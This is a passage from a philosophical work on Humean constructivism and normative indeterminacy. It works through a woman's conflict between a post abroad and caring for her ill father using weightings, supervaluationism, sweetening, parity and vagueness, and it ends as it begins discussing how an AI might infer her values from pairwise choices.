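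The fourth premise is true of people whose values conflict, but Greif draws too strong a conclusion from it. He says that without a judgment that fixes the order of consideration, people have no reasons whatsoever. Yet J3, J4 and J5 survive in all 120 orders, and only the choice between J1 and J2 depends on the order. Ines therefore has reason to tell her sister by the end of the month, whatever the order. Someone whose judgments were all consistent would keep them all in any order.

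### One strong value against several weaker ones

Even if Street is entitled to the priority rule, it is unclear how to apply it when one side has several values. Greif imagines a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her religion, her moral condemnation of homosexuality and her fear of rejection. Her orientation might be stronger than each of these but weaker than all of them together. He argues that the concept of valuing is not precise enough to determine what it would mean for a group of values to be collectively stronger than a single one.

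Street could simplify the case a little, because she distinguishes values from mere desires. The woman's fear of rejection may not be a value if she does not think that rejection matters. But her religion and her moral views would remain, along with the question of how to combine them.

The answer can vary a lot, as this example shows. Marta has inherited a farm and could work it herself, sell it, or let it to a neighbour. The table gives the values behind each option and their strengths out of ten. Each value has a link to every other value of hers that it supports or is supported by, and the last column gives the total number of links for each option.

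| Option | Values behind it | Strongest value | Sum of strengths | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work it | Keeping a promise to her grandmother (9) | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Sell it | Clearing her debts (5), travelling (4), living near friends (4) | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Let it | Time with her children (6), helping the village (5) | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Marta should work the farm if she goes by her single strongest value, sell it if she adds up the strengths of her values, and rent it out if she counts the links between them.

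Each method also has a weakness. Going by the strongest value ignores everything else, so one value of 9 would outweigh any number of 8s. Adding the strengths avoids this, but it can count the same thing twice. If Marta wants to travel and to live near friends only because she is lonely on the farm, the two values may be one. Counting links treats a link to a trivial value the same as a link to an important one. The count can also rise just because a value is divided more finely. If Marta splits "helping the village" into helping the school and helping the shop, and each supports the other, she has created new links without caring about anything new.

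Street's notion of depth includes both strength and centrality, so she would presumably combine these measures. But then she needs to say how much each of them counts. Let *c* be the weight on the strongest value and 1 − *c* the weight on links. The depth of each of the two leading options is:

- Work it: 9*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 2 + 7*c*
- Let it: 6*c* + 7(1 − *c*) = 7 − *c*

Working the farm has more depth behind it than letting it when *c* is above 0.625, and less when *c* is below. The two are equal at 0.625, and selling never comes first. Marta now has to weight strength against centrality, just as Ines had to weight career against care. If Marta's standpoint allows values of *c* on both sides of 0.625, the indeterminacy remains, but it is now about how to weight strength against centrality.

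### Other tie-breakers within the person

People have values about their values, and these might decide a conflict that can't be settled by asking which value is deeper. Street hopes to find such values in people's judgments about trade-offs. In a passage that Greif quotes, she adds that a judgment about trade-offs must itself hold up when checked against the person's other judgments. Alex's view about how much health to give up for smoking may fail this test, given what he wants to do in his seventies.

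Greif considers a similar device, a judgment about the order in which to consider one's values, and doubts that people normally have one. That seems too pessimistic, since plenty of people would sincerely say that family comes first or that work comes before pleasure. If Ines held one such view and nothing else she valued counted against it, her conflict would be resolved. But such views are often rough, and people can hold several that conflict. Ines might believe that family comes first and also that parents shouldn't expect their children to give up their own lives. She would then need a further judgment to decide between these two views, and the indeterminacy would now be about which of them takes priority.

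Philosophers of action know this problem from Harry Frankfurt, who identified a person with her second-order desires, which are desires about which of her ordinary desires should move her to act. Critics replied that second-order desires would need endorsement from third-order ones, and so on without end. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, proposes to stop the regress by identifying the agent with the coherent set of her values. This may work for someone with only one such set, but Ines has two, one with J1 and one with J2, and the proposal does not determine which one to identify her with.

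Bratman has raised a different concern, about how a theory of agency fits with the reasons a constructivist builds from a person's judgments. What a person judges valuable may not match the attitudes that actually organise her life, which for Bratman include her policies about what to give weight to. Suppose Ines ranks career and care equally when asked, but has organised the last ten years around her research. If those ten years show where she stands, they might break the tie in favour of the post. A constructivist would first have to explain why they count for more than her considered judgment that the two matter equally. And if she has made room for both her research and her father, her attitudes are as divided as her judgments.

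Walden looks beyond a person's values. He argues that some features of people shape their reasoning without being values, and calls these "further factors". They include having a human body and having absorbed the norms of a particular society. Igor, for example, grew up in a culture of honour, and another man has just insulted him. Intuitively, Igor has a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But Street's rule about means doesn't give him this reason, because a duel isn't strictly necessary to save his honour. He could instead humiliate the man in some ingenious way, or persuade everyone that duelling is barbaric.

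Igor has probably never considered most of these alternatives, so Walden thinks that crediting him with opinions about all of them, in order to work out which is best, attributes far too many attitudes to him. The simpler explanation is that Igor's upbringing has left him with a "background framework" in which they are not real options, so a duel is, for practical purposes, the only way. Walden compares these frameworks to the paradigms that Thomas Kuhn described in science. Any set of observations is compatible with infinitely many theories, and a paradigm helps scientists choose among them by defining which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. A framework can do something similar for values, often by implicitly ranking them.

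If Ines grew up believing that a daughter simply does not leave a sick parent, that belief could settle her choice. But her judgment that she ought to take the post suggests that going abroad is a real option. A framework would therefore have to help by ranking her values, and she may have absorbed more than one framework. She may have learned from her family to put parents first, and from her training as a researcher not to turn down such a post. The conflict between J1 and J2 would then reappear as a conflict between two frameworks.

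Frameworks can also create conflicts. In another of Walden's examples, Igor wants a cup of tea before an appointment, but the queue is so long that he would be late. He could have both if he pushed in, but he has absorbed the norm of queuing, so pushing in is not an option for him and he has to choose. Walden says this holds even if Igor sees little value in the norm. That should trouble a Humean constructivist, who starts from the idea that a person's reasons depend on what she values. If a norm that Ines did not endorse ranked her father above her career, it would remove the indeterminacy, but the result would no longer clearly be her own.

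### How lopsided a conflict must be

Depth works best when one side clearly outweighs the other, and Ines's figures show how clear the difference has to be. Her admissible weights on career run from 0.4 to 0.6, and Go and Stay are equally good at 0.5. Suppose her father's illness were mild, so that staying scored 4 for his care instead of 7. Stay would then be worth 3*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 − *w*, and the two options would be equal at a weight of about 0.29, which is below her whole range. She ought then to go under every admissible weighting, so she would not need to know exactly how much she values her career.

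Beth's conflict is a stronger example of this, since she could not seriously accept any weighting that put a bowl of chili above her life. The priority rule is useful to her because she doesn't know about the nuts. People who know the facts rarely agonise over such cases. They more often struggle with conflicts between values of similar depth, where the rule gives little help, whether both values are shallow, as with the soup and the salad, or both are deep. With her father as ill as he is, Ines would need something that moved her whole range above or below 0.5. Comparing the depth of her values will not do that if her career and her father are each bound up with about as much of the rest of her life.

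## What remains true when nothing decides the conflict

If nothing in Ines's standpoint favours either resolution, not even the depth of her values, there is no fact about whether she ought to take the post. A pessimist might go further and say that she has no reason to take it or to turn it down. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that Street's theory leads to a conclusion like this, at least for someone whose own judgments flatly contradict each other.

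### The diner who has no reason to order

The paper's example is the diner who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also the reverse. She isn't merely wavering. The argument about her has five steps:

1. On Street's view, a person has a reason only if it follows from a judgment she makes, openly or implicitly.
2. Nobody can knowingly make two flatly contradictory judgments. Someone who seems to do so has made neither.
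3. So the diner has not judged that she ought to have the soup, or that she ought to have the salad.
4. She has made no other judgment that favours either dish. She knows that both are cheap and filling, but she doesn't take that as a reason to order them.
5. So she has no reason to order the soup and no reason to order the salad.

It is natural to say that the diner has exaggerated twice, and that she has some reason to order each dish but conclusive reason to order neither. But this is hard to derive from Street's theory. A judgment can include others only if it is genuine. The diner's judgment that she ought to have the soup isn't genuine, so it can't include the judgment that she has at least some reason to have it.

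The diner did judge that she ought to have lunch, so a constructivist could start from there. Either the soup or the salad would be a sufficient means to lunch, so neither is necessary. If people have a reason to take any sufficient means to an end they ought to pursue, the diner has a reason to order each dish. The paper rejects this principle because it also implies that a hungry person has a reason to kill herself. Defenders usually answer that she does have this reason, but it is so slight that mentioning it would be misleading.

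The paper replies that this answer fits poorly with constructivism. Most people judge that they have no reason at all to kill themselves, and may hold this judgment deeply. Street says that deep judgments prevail over shallow ones, yet here a deep judgment would be overridden by a trivial reason that follows from wanting lunch. Perhaps some people who say "no reason" only mean "no reason worth mentioning", but the philosopher John Broome presumably means it literally, since he explicitly rejects the principle about sufficient means.

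A constructivist could add an exception, so that a sufficient means gives a person a reason *unless she judges that it doesn't*. The paper objects that the same exception would then have to apply to necessary means, leaving the traveller who doesn't realise she has to fly with no reason to go to Rome. Extending the exception this way seems to be the weakest step in the argument. It is incoherent to insist on going to Rome and knowingly see no reason to take the only route there, whereas a person who wants lunch and sees no reason to die is coherent, because she has other ways to stop being hungry. That looks like a principled ground for treating the two rules differently. But Street's rules are supposed to be part of what judging is, and a rule that lapses whenever someone rejects it doesn't fit that description very well.

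The last repair relies on a disjunction, an "or" statement. Ordering the soup or the salad *is* a necessary means to lunch, since the café offers nothing else. So the diner ought to order the soup or the salad, and perhaps anyone who ought to do one of two things has some reason to do each. The paper's counterexample is someone who judges that, to be rid of her hunger, she ought to have lunch or kill herself. The principle would again give her a reason to kill herself, even if she has never judged that she has one.

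This answer affects only the second half of the repair. The first half needs nothing beyond Street's rule about necessary means, and the paper accepts that she can use it. That concession matters more than the paper acknowledges. When Street discusses perfectly coherent people with bizarre values, she suggests that after long talks with them we might just say "Go for it". The paper says it would be absurd to tell this to a diner who is about to go without lunch. But a constructivist doesn't have to say it, because the diner ought to order one of the two dishes and makes a mistake by her own standards if she orders nothing. On Street's theory, she still has no reason to order the soup in particular, which is odd, but much less odd than having no reason to order anything.

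### How much of the problem Ines shares

Whether J1 and J2 contradict each other in the same way depends on what "ought" means in them. If it means that Ines has conclusive reason to do something, she is in the diner's position. Her two judgments clash only because she cannot be in two places at once, and she has that fact clearly in mind. By the paper's argument, she has then made neither J1 nor J2. Beth's judgments, by contrast, were both genuine because she did not know about the nuts in her chili. If "ought" means only that Ines has a *pro tanto* reason, J1 and J2 do not contradict each other and both survive.

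J3, J4 and J5 survive on either reading. Without J1 and J2 her list is consistent, so the only coherent resolution is to keep all of it. But her choice is still undetermined, because she has to weigh J3 against J4, and some of her admissible weightings favour going while others favour staying.

Probably few people are ever in the diner's position. Someone in Ines's situation is more likely to be sure on Monday that she must go and sure on Thursday that she must stay. She makes one genuine judgment each day, and her list of five describes what she accepts over the month. So it is reasonable to count both J1 and J2 as part of her standpoint and to ask what the two resolutions have in common. The paper grants that its case may be purely hypothetical, but cites Street's own view that a theory of value must hold up in hypothetical cases.

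### What a person's attitudes entail

Schwartz and Velasco hold that "she ought to have the soup" is a claim about what the diner's plans and beliefs entail, not another of those plans or beliefs. If so, her two judgments can both be false without cancelling anything. She plans to have lunch, and ordering either dish makes lunch more likely, so she passes Schwartz and Velasco's weaker test for having a reason to order each. The account also makes the hungry person's case less troubling. When she says that she has no reason to kill herself, she is making a claim about what her attitudes support, and by the weaker test that claim is false. But her plan to go on living is intact and far outweighs the slight reason on the other side, so no deep value has lost to a shallow one. The drawback is that the account departs from Street, who holds that judgments about reasons are what create reasons.

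The difficulty returns if the diner has a *plan* to have the soup and a *plan* to have the salad instead. On the strict definition, inconsistent plans entail everything, which is why Ines was obligated to dye her hair green. Schwartz and Velasco also sketch a version that uses rules of inference instead of possible worlds. On this version, an act follows from a person's attitudes if she could reach it by steps such as adopting the necessary means to an end. If that is the only kind of step, Ines's attitudes about the post and her father no longer commit her to dyeing her hair. But she still gets contradictory instructions about the post, so this version removes the irrelevant obligation without giving her usable advice.

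Their looser definition, which ranks a person's options, works better. Under this definition, a person ought to do whatever every top-ranked option includes. In their example, a man who wants to get to Amarillo, a city far to the north, could walk, hitchhike, take the bus or drive. If driving ranks highest, he ought to drive. If driving and taking the bus tie for first place, it is false that he ought to drive and false that he ought to take the bus. But he ought to do one or the other, and he ought to go north, since both options take him there.

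Ines's options tie in this way when career has a weight of 0.5, since Go and Stay are then each worth 5. At that weight she ought to do one or the other, but there is no particular one she ought to do. At every other weight, a single option ranks first. But her standpoint fixes the weight only within a range, and different ways of making the ranking precise put different options first. The definition therefore needs a supplement for cases like hers.

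*Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) defends the same "one or the other" answer for moral obligations. Suppose Ines ought to go and also ought to stay. If obligations add up, she ought to do both. But she can't do both, so this is false if people are obliged to do only what they can do. Brink grants that some conflicts have no solution, but he denies that they leave a person with two incompatible all-things-considered obligations. In his view, Ines's only such obligation is to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting claims.

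### Truth on every resolution

Philosophers have developed a family of theories called *supervaluationism* to deal with vague words. A scarf may be on the border between red and orange, so that no fact settles which it is. But wherever someone draws a precise line between the two colours, the scarf will fall on one side of it. So "it is red or orange" is true wherever the line goes, while "it is red" is true only for some lines. Supervaluationist theories start from this idea. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) calls the precise ways to draw the line "sharpenings" and applies the idea to claims about what people ought to do.

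For Ines, the sharpenings are her coherent resolutions or her admissible weightings. A claim about what she ought to do is determinately true if it is true on all of them, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. Her two resolutions give these results:

| Claim | If she drops J2 | If she drops J1 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ought to tell her sister by the end of the month | True | True | Determinately true |
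| She ought to do one or the other | True | True | Determinately true |
| She ought to take the post | True | False | Indeterminate |
| She ought to look after her father in person | False | True | Indeterminate |
| She ought to do both | False | False | Determinately false |

She also determinately ought to make up her mind in time. Since both resolutions include J4, she determinately has a reason to make sure someone looks after her father well if she goes.

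This approach keeps more than full meet, which left Ines with no judgment about whether she should do at least one of the two things. It works out the consequences of each resolution before comparing them. "She ought to do one or the other" is not listed in either resolution, but it follows from both, so this approach keeps it.

Suppose Ines could also turn down the post, stay at home and leave her father's care to others. This third course would score 3 for career, as staying does, and only 2 for care, as going does. Its value is 3*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + *w*, which is at most 2.6 within her admissible range, while Go and Stay are always worth at least 4.4. Every admissible weighting therefore ranks it below both, so she determinately ought not to choose it, even though nothing settles which of the other two she should choose.

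"She ought to do one or the other" is a different claim from "either she ought to go, or she ought to stay". Both are determinately true on the two resolutions. But at a weight of exactly 0.5 the options tie, so "she ought to go" and "she ought to stay" are both false. The first claim therefore holds at every admissible weight, but the second fails at 0.5. The first is also more useful, because it is an ordinary instruction, like "take the stairs or the lift".

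### Rival readings of an indeterminate claim

It remains unclear what to say about "Ines ought to take the post", which is true on one resolution and false on the other. Williams compares several answers:

- *Gap*: the claim is neither true nor false, because truth requires truth on all sharpenings. Derek Parfit held a view of this general kind about some questions of value, and compared them to asking whether a man with thinning hair is bald.
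- *Glut*: the claim is both true and false, because truth on some sharpening is enough.
- *Degrees*: the claim is partly true, in proportion to how many sharpenings make it true.
- *Classical*: exactly one sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which.

A Humean constructivist has good reason to prefer the gap reading. If a claim about Ines's reasons is true only when it follows from her standpoint, and neither "she ought to go" nor its denial follows, then neither is true. Street's definitions come closer to the glut reading because, as Walden noticed, they count both claims as correct. On the glut reading, "Ines ought to go" and "Ines ought to stay" are both true, but their conjunction is not, because no resolution makes it true that she ought to do both.

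The degree reading fits Ines's case badly. On her original scale, going comes out better in half of the admissible range, so "she ought to go" is half true. But if she doubles the care scores, going comes out better in only 7/15 of the new range, or about 47 per cent. If her rule were to do whatever it is most nearly true that she ought to do, she would now have to stay, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

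The classical reading preserves ordinary logic. Williams's *Classicism and Indeterminacy* describes it this way: an indeterminate claim is either true or false, but it is not definitely true or definitely false. This does not imply that Ines could find out which it is by thinking harder. Still, a constructivist may wonder what it means to call one resolution correct when nothing in Ines's standpoint favours it.

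The choice between readings can affect what someone should do. Williams imagines a bowerbird that wants as many blue objects as possible. It can peck right to get one clearly blue object or left to get two borderline ones. Suppose the bird should count the objects of which it is *true* that they are blue. On the gap reading, the borderline objects add nothing, so it should peck right. On the glut reading, they add two, so it should peck left. On the degree reading, the answer depends on how blue they are. If each is blue to degree 0.6, the pair counts for 1.2 and left is better, but if each is blue to degree 0.4, the pair counts for 0.8 and right is better.

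Williams doubts that this method extends very naturally to conflicts between values, where the indeterminacy is in how to combine two scores rather than in which objects to count. That seems right about Ines, who would still need a way to weigh career against care before there was anything to count. On all four readings, however, she ought to tell her sister and ought to do one or the other, because those claims are true on every sharpening.

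### Whether "one or the other" is any guidance

The main objection to this answer is that it doesn't help Ines choose. The theory implies that she ought to go or stay, which she probably knew already. A true "or" statement normally helps because one half is true and further inquiry may show which. Here neither half is determinately true, so there is nothing further to find out.

The determinate truths rule out some things that people in Ines's position actually do. She might put off the decision until the post has gone to someone else, having spent the year neither working abroad nor looking after her father. She might let the end of the month pass without telling her sister anything. Both would be mistakes on every resolution, so she can know this without settling the conflict.

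Williams also proposes that an option is permissible to choose unless it is determinately impermissible, so Ines may go or stay. He defends this by asking who could fairly criticise her afterwards. Suppose she goes and her sister says she did wrong. If the sister means that Ines went against her own reasons, she must hold that Ines ought to have stayed, and so she takes a side on a question that Ines's standpoint leaves open. Someone who stays neutral on that question has no ground for the complaint.

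This defence depends on the classical reading. On the glut reading, it is true both that going was permissible and that it was impermissible, so someone can criticise Ines without taking sides. On the gap reading, it is not true that going was permissible, which might also seem to be a ground for criticism. Williams suggests that supporters of either reading should still let a person do either, because she can follow the advice "do either" but not "do neither". A constructivist who prefers the gap reading can say the same about Ines. Doing neither would be worse on every admissible weighting, so the lack of a determinately right option can hardly count against her for choosing to go or to stay.

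## How indeterminacy differs from ignorance, ties and parity

Ines may go or stay if nothing in her standpoint decides between them. But her being unable to say which is better does not show that nothing decides, because her difficulty could have any of these explanations:

- *Ignorance*: one option is better, or they are equally good, but she does not know which.
- *Tie*: the options are exactly equally good.
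- *Parity*: the options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposed this relation.
- *Indeterminacy*: one option is better on some admissible weightings and the other is better on others, so no fact settles which is better.

The philosopher Joseph Raz added another possibility, that some options cannot be compared at all.

An example from Williams separates ignorance from indeterminacy. A voter prefers Fred's policies to Mary's but may have promised Mary his vote at a party. If he can't remember what he said, a recording of the conversation would help. Suppose instead that he remembers every word, but he was fairly drunk and spoke ambiguously, so it was a borderline case of promising. He would then learn nothing new from a recording.

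### The sweetening test

A good way to test for a tie is a *sweetening*, a small improvement to one option. Suppose a donor can pay by Visa or Mastercard and has no reason to prefer either. If Visa offers to add half a per cent to the donation, Williams says, it would be mad not to use Visa. Any improvement, however small, breaks a tie, because whatever is better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

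Now suppose the post abroad becomes slightly more attractive, so that Go scores 8.3 for career instead of 8, and still scores 2 for care. Go is then worth 8.3*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 6.3*w*. Stay is still worth 7 − 4*w*, so the two are equal when 10.3*w* = 5, or *w* ≈ 0.485.

| Weight on career | Go | Sweetened Go | Stay | Better of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.52 | 5.4 | Stay |
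| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.15 | 5.0 | Sweetened Go |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.78 | 4.6 | Sweetened Go |

The sweetening moves the weight at which Go and Stay are equal from 0.5 to 0.485, but that is still inside Ines's admissible range of 0.4 to 0.6, so the conflict remains. If her standpoint had fixed the weight at exactly 0.5, Go and Stay would have tied and the sweetening would have broken the tie.

A big enough improvement does settle the conflict. If the post allowed her enough time at home to raise Go's care score from 2 to 4, going would be better at every admissible weight. The size of the improvement needed depends on how wide the range of weights is. For someone whose weights ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, the extra 0.3 for career would have been enough, even though her options were not tied before. So resolving a conflict by sweetening doesn't prove that the options were tied, although a conflict that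 survives sweetening is not a tie.

The test also can't distinguish indeterminacy from ignorance. Suppose Ines's true weight is 0.47, but she knows only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Staying is better both before and after the sweetening, but she can't tell in either case. Even a real tie would give the same result if she didn't know it was a tie, because she wouldn't know that the sweetening had broken it.

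### What the sweetening test proves about comparison

Philosophers have built an argument on cases like this. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the Small-Improvement Argument. Applied to Ines, it runs:

1. Neither Go nor Stay is better than the other.
2. Sweetened Go is better than Go.
3. Sweetened Go is not better than Stay.
4. So Go and Stay are not equally good.
5. Two options are comparable only if one is better or they are equally good.
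6. So Go and Stay are not comparable.

Raz accepts the whole argument. Constantinescu (2011) explains in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* that, on Raz's account, it is simply false that Go is better, false that it is worse and false that the two are equally good. Raz also thinks some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, give his example of someone who will not consider exchanging time with a spouse for money, and whose marriage partly consists in that refusal. Some people may feel this way about a dying parent. Ines does not, because she has views about how much care a given gain in her career is worth.

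Those who explain such cases by ignorance object that nobody is in a position to assert the first and third premises, because one option may be better without Ines being able to see it. Chang replies with the example of a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be missing, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her.

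For cases where people lack this authority, Chang describes a hiring committee that compares the published work of two philosophers. The members read everything, consult experts around the world and argue at length, then conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence that neither is ahead, rather than just a lack of evidence that one is. This reply is reasonable for the committee, but Ines has not yet investigated as thoroughly.

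#### Chang's case for parity

Chang accepts the first four steps and rejects the fifth. She imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and therefore call two equally good things incomparable. They have overlooked a relation, and people who recognise only three relations may have made the same mistake.

Chang's main argument against Raz starts with a version of Stay in which Ines could do so little for her father that staying is plainly worse than going. We then improve that version very slightly, again and again, until it matches Ines's actual situation. Chang finds it very hard to believe that one slight improvement could make two comparable options incomparable. If it can't, Stay as it really is must also be comparable with Go. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, they must be related in some fourth way.

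Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning would prove that 10,000 grains of sand are not a heap, because one grain is not a heap and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Chang replies that things are either comparable or not, whereas vague words such as "red" apply in degrees. She grants that this may not be decisive. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, think it is reasonable to expect "comparable" to have a vague boundary, and nothing in Chang's example seems to rule this out.

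#### Broome's case for vagueness

John Broome thinks the word "better" is vague. On his view, the first and third premises are neither true nor false, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. With Ines's figures, the premise "Neither is better" is true only at a weight of exactly 0.5, and the premise "Sweetened Go is not better than Stay" is true only at weights up to about 0.485. No admissible weight makes both true, although each can sound right by itself.

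Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, studies such cases by holding one option fixed and varying the other. Keep Go as it is, and vary how much good Ines could do her father by staying:

- If Stay's care score is below about 5.3, going is better at every admissible weight.
- If it is above 9.5, staying is better at every admissible weight.
- In between, the answer depends on the weight. Her actual score of 7 falls here.

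No version of Stay in this middle zone can be exactly as good as Go. If the version that scores 7 were exactly as good, every higher-scoring version would be better than Go and every lower-scoring one would be worse, so there would be no middle zone.

Raz and Broome disagree about what is true inside the zone. Raz holds that it is false that staying is better and also false that going is better. Broome objects that the zone would then need sharp edges, so that at some exact score, slightly more help for her father would turn "staying is better" from false to true. A blurred edge would be more natural, with some scores at which it is false that going is better but neither true nor false that staying is better.

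Broome's *collapsing principle* rules out a blurred edge of this kind. Under this principle, if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. His example is the naming of Canberra's suburbs after great Australians, with two candidates, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is the greater, but not false that Exe is, the next suburb should obviously be named after Exe. Broome thinks this could not be obvious unless Exe were the greater. The principle excludes every blurred case from Raz's zone, which leaves the zone with implausibly sharp edges. Broome concludes that "better" is vague throughout the zone.

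His own view also has a boundary, where "staying is better" stops being true without becoming false, and he describes this as the lesser evil. Ines's zone has exact limits only because her range of weights does. A real person's range probably ends gradually on both sides.

Elson later gave a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He imagines a holidaymaker who cares only whether a country is large, and prefers those that are. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is better. But that could be true only if France were definitely large, and it isn't. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's edited volume, Broome accepts this counterexample, though he thinks the principle may still hold in common cases.

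That chapter relies more on a different argument. As Ines can do more for her father, the claim that staying is better should become progressively truer, and on Broome's account it does. When Stay scores 6 for care, weights from 0.4 to about 0.44 favour staying. When it scores 8, weights from 0.4 to about 0.55 do. Changing the scale would not affect this comparison, which depends only on whether one set of weights contains the other. On Raz's account, "staying is better" is simply false throughout the zone. He could reply that a false claim can come closer to being true, so the argument supports Broome without refuting Raz.

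Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out the alternatives, and offers a model that allows both. In this model, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Piggins and Salles describe the model as containing a set of rankings, some of which put one option first and some the other. Ines's admissible weightings also provide such a set. The same figures can therefore represent parity or indeterminacy, depending on whether each ranking is a preference she may rationally have or a way to make "better" precise.

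### Why unease remains after choosing

Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that hard comparisons leave a question open even after a person chooses. Suppose Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack and Jill give different answers about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they do disagree, and flipping a coin would not settle it. Chang calls the open question a *resolutional remainder* and takes it as evidence that hard comparisons are not borderline cases.

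Williams defends Broome's view by reducing conflict between values to indeterminacy about their weights. He thinks Herbert is a misleading example because nothing important depends on where Jack puts him. To show this, he constructs a case with high stakes and indeterminacy but no difficulty in weighing different values. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body so much that no fact settles whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. Alpha will receive some luxuries, and she must decide who does forced labour in exchange for them. She can choose Beta, a stranger, or Omega, who would have to work twice as hard and twice as long. If Omega is Alpha, Omega should do the labour, since she will have enjoyed the luxuries. If not, Beta should do it, because Beta would suffer less.

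Cutting Beta's work from a day to 23 hours doesn't help Alpha decide, so the case passes the sweetening test, as Ines's does. Flipping a coin would also seem callous, and Alpha could well keep wondering whether she had done the right thing.

Williams distinguishes this unease from regret. Someone who can save only one of two cats from a fire may feel terrible about the other cat, but can be sure of having done the best thing possible. He explains the unease in four steps:

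1. By acting, a person commits herself to a view on the unsettled question. If Ines goes, she implicitly judges that her career carries enough weight to justify going.
2. Someone in the same position could have chosen the opposite, and each would judge that the other was wrong.
3. Both reached their views in the same way, by making a judgment with nothing to support it. So each has to admit that this way of deciding is unreliable.
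4. People who think they formed a belief unreliably are tempted to reopen the question.

He also argues that choosing one way commits a person to similar choices later. The explanation also predicts that people will avoid taking sides on an indeterminate question when they can. For example, if Alpha could do the work herself before entering the machine, she clearly should, because then the person who enjoyed the luxuries would certainly be the one who had done the work for them.

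In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that Williams has explained the wrong thing, because the remainder is not a feeling and doesn't depend on high stakes. A teacher who flips a coin to decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful may feel calm, but the coin hasn't settled the question. A coin doesn't settle whether Herbert was bald either, so Chang must mean that there is still something to argue about in the case of the paintings but not in Herbert's.

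For a Humean constructivist, whether anything remains to argue about depends on the person's standpoint. This also weakens Williams's second step, which requires someone whose standpoint matches Ines's exactly. If a friend with different values stays with her own father, Ines has no reason to think the friend was wrong. Even if their standpoints did match, neither woman would have to judge the other mistaken if both knew that their standpoint left the question open and accepted the gap reading. They might still feel uneasy, but for the simpler reason that each suspects her standpoint did contain an answer and that she chose before finding it.

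### Which diagnoses fit a standpoint view

A Humean constructivist can't say that Ines is ignorant of a fact about her reasons that holds independently of her values, because on this view no such facts exist. If her true weight is 0.47, something in her standpoint must make it so.

Ties are possible but probably rare. For a tie, Ines would have to treat the two options as exactly equal, so that the slightest improvement to the post would be enough for her to choose to go abroad. A friend who says "it's a toss-up" usually doesn't mean that the options are exactly equal.

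Parity is also possible, at least if it depends on the person's values. Chang's argument doesn't depend on whether the considerations in a comparison are objective, so a constructivist could accept it. The claim "neither is better" is true if Go and Stay are on a par, but not if it is indeterminate which is better. For a constructivist, then, parity requires Ines's standpoint to support the verdict that neither is better. If her standpoint merely leaves the exact weight unsettled, it is indeterminate which is better.

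Chang suggests a way to tell indeterminacy from parity. In a borderline case of baldness, someone willing to say "bald" is about as willing to say "not bald". With parity, a person is steadily inclined to deny that either option is better. Indeterminacy therefore better fits someone who is sure on Monday that she must go and sure on Thursday that she must stay, while parity better fits someone who calmly reports, week after week, that neither is better. This evidence is weak, because a change of mood could also explain the switch between Monday and Thursday. But Ines may choose either option under both diagnoses, and Chang adds that a person whose options are on a par can create a new reason by committing herself to one of them.

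### Looking for an unnoticed trade-off

Ines can also be ignorant of her own standpoint, because she can be unaware of a judgment about trade-offs that she already accepts. Chang's coffee drinker can hardly be wrong about which drink tastes better to her, but Ines can be wrong about some of what follows from her values.

Suppose Ines remembers a colleague who moved abroad while his mother was ill. On her scales, he gained 5 points of career and lost 6 points of care. She still thinks he was right to go. If she would apply the same standard to herself, 5*w* must be at least 6(1 − *w*), so *w* is at least 6/11, or about 0.545. Going is better at every weight from there to 0.6, which resolves her conflict. If the colleague had lost only 4 points of care, the minimum would be about 0.444, which narrows her range but leaves 0.5 inside it. She should therefore look for cases where someone gained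 in career and lost slightly more in care, or gained in care and lost slightly more in career.

A remembered reaction isn't conclusive. Ines may have approved of the move because the colleague's brother lived next door to their mother, or she may hold herself to a stricter standard than she holds other people. Thinking about such cases may also lead her to form a new judgment, which she could then mistake for an old one. A judgment she already held should help explain what she thought and did before anyone asked, so her past choices may be some evidence of it. An answer she has just made up is more likely to change with the wording of the question.

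Ignorance and indeterminacy feel the same and respond to sweetening in the same way, so Ines has good reason to search for an answer before concluding that her values don't give one. Suppose the weight that follows from her standpoint is 0.58. Going is then worth 5.48 and staying 4.68. If she declared the question indeterminate and flipped a coin, she would have an even chance of choosing the option that is worse by her own standards. If the question is indeterminate and she searches anyway, she loses only some time and effort.

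If she found no answer, that would not prove there was none, but it would be stronger evidence if she had looked carefully where an answer was likely to be. She also can't search indefinitely, because under J5 she ought to tell her sister her decision by the end of the month.

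## What an AI can learn about unsettled values

Suppose Ines asks an AI system to help her search before the end of the month. The AI has to infer her values from what she says and chooses, and a common method is to show her pairs of options and record which one she picks from each. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt. The AI's method of interpreting Ines's choices affects what it can learn from them, and the most common model can't represent a conflict like hers.

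### One score for each option

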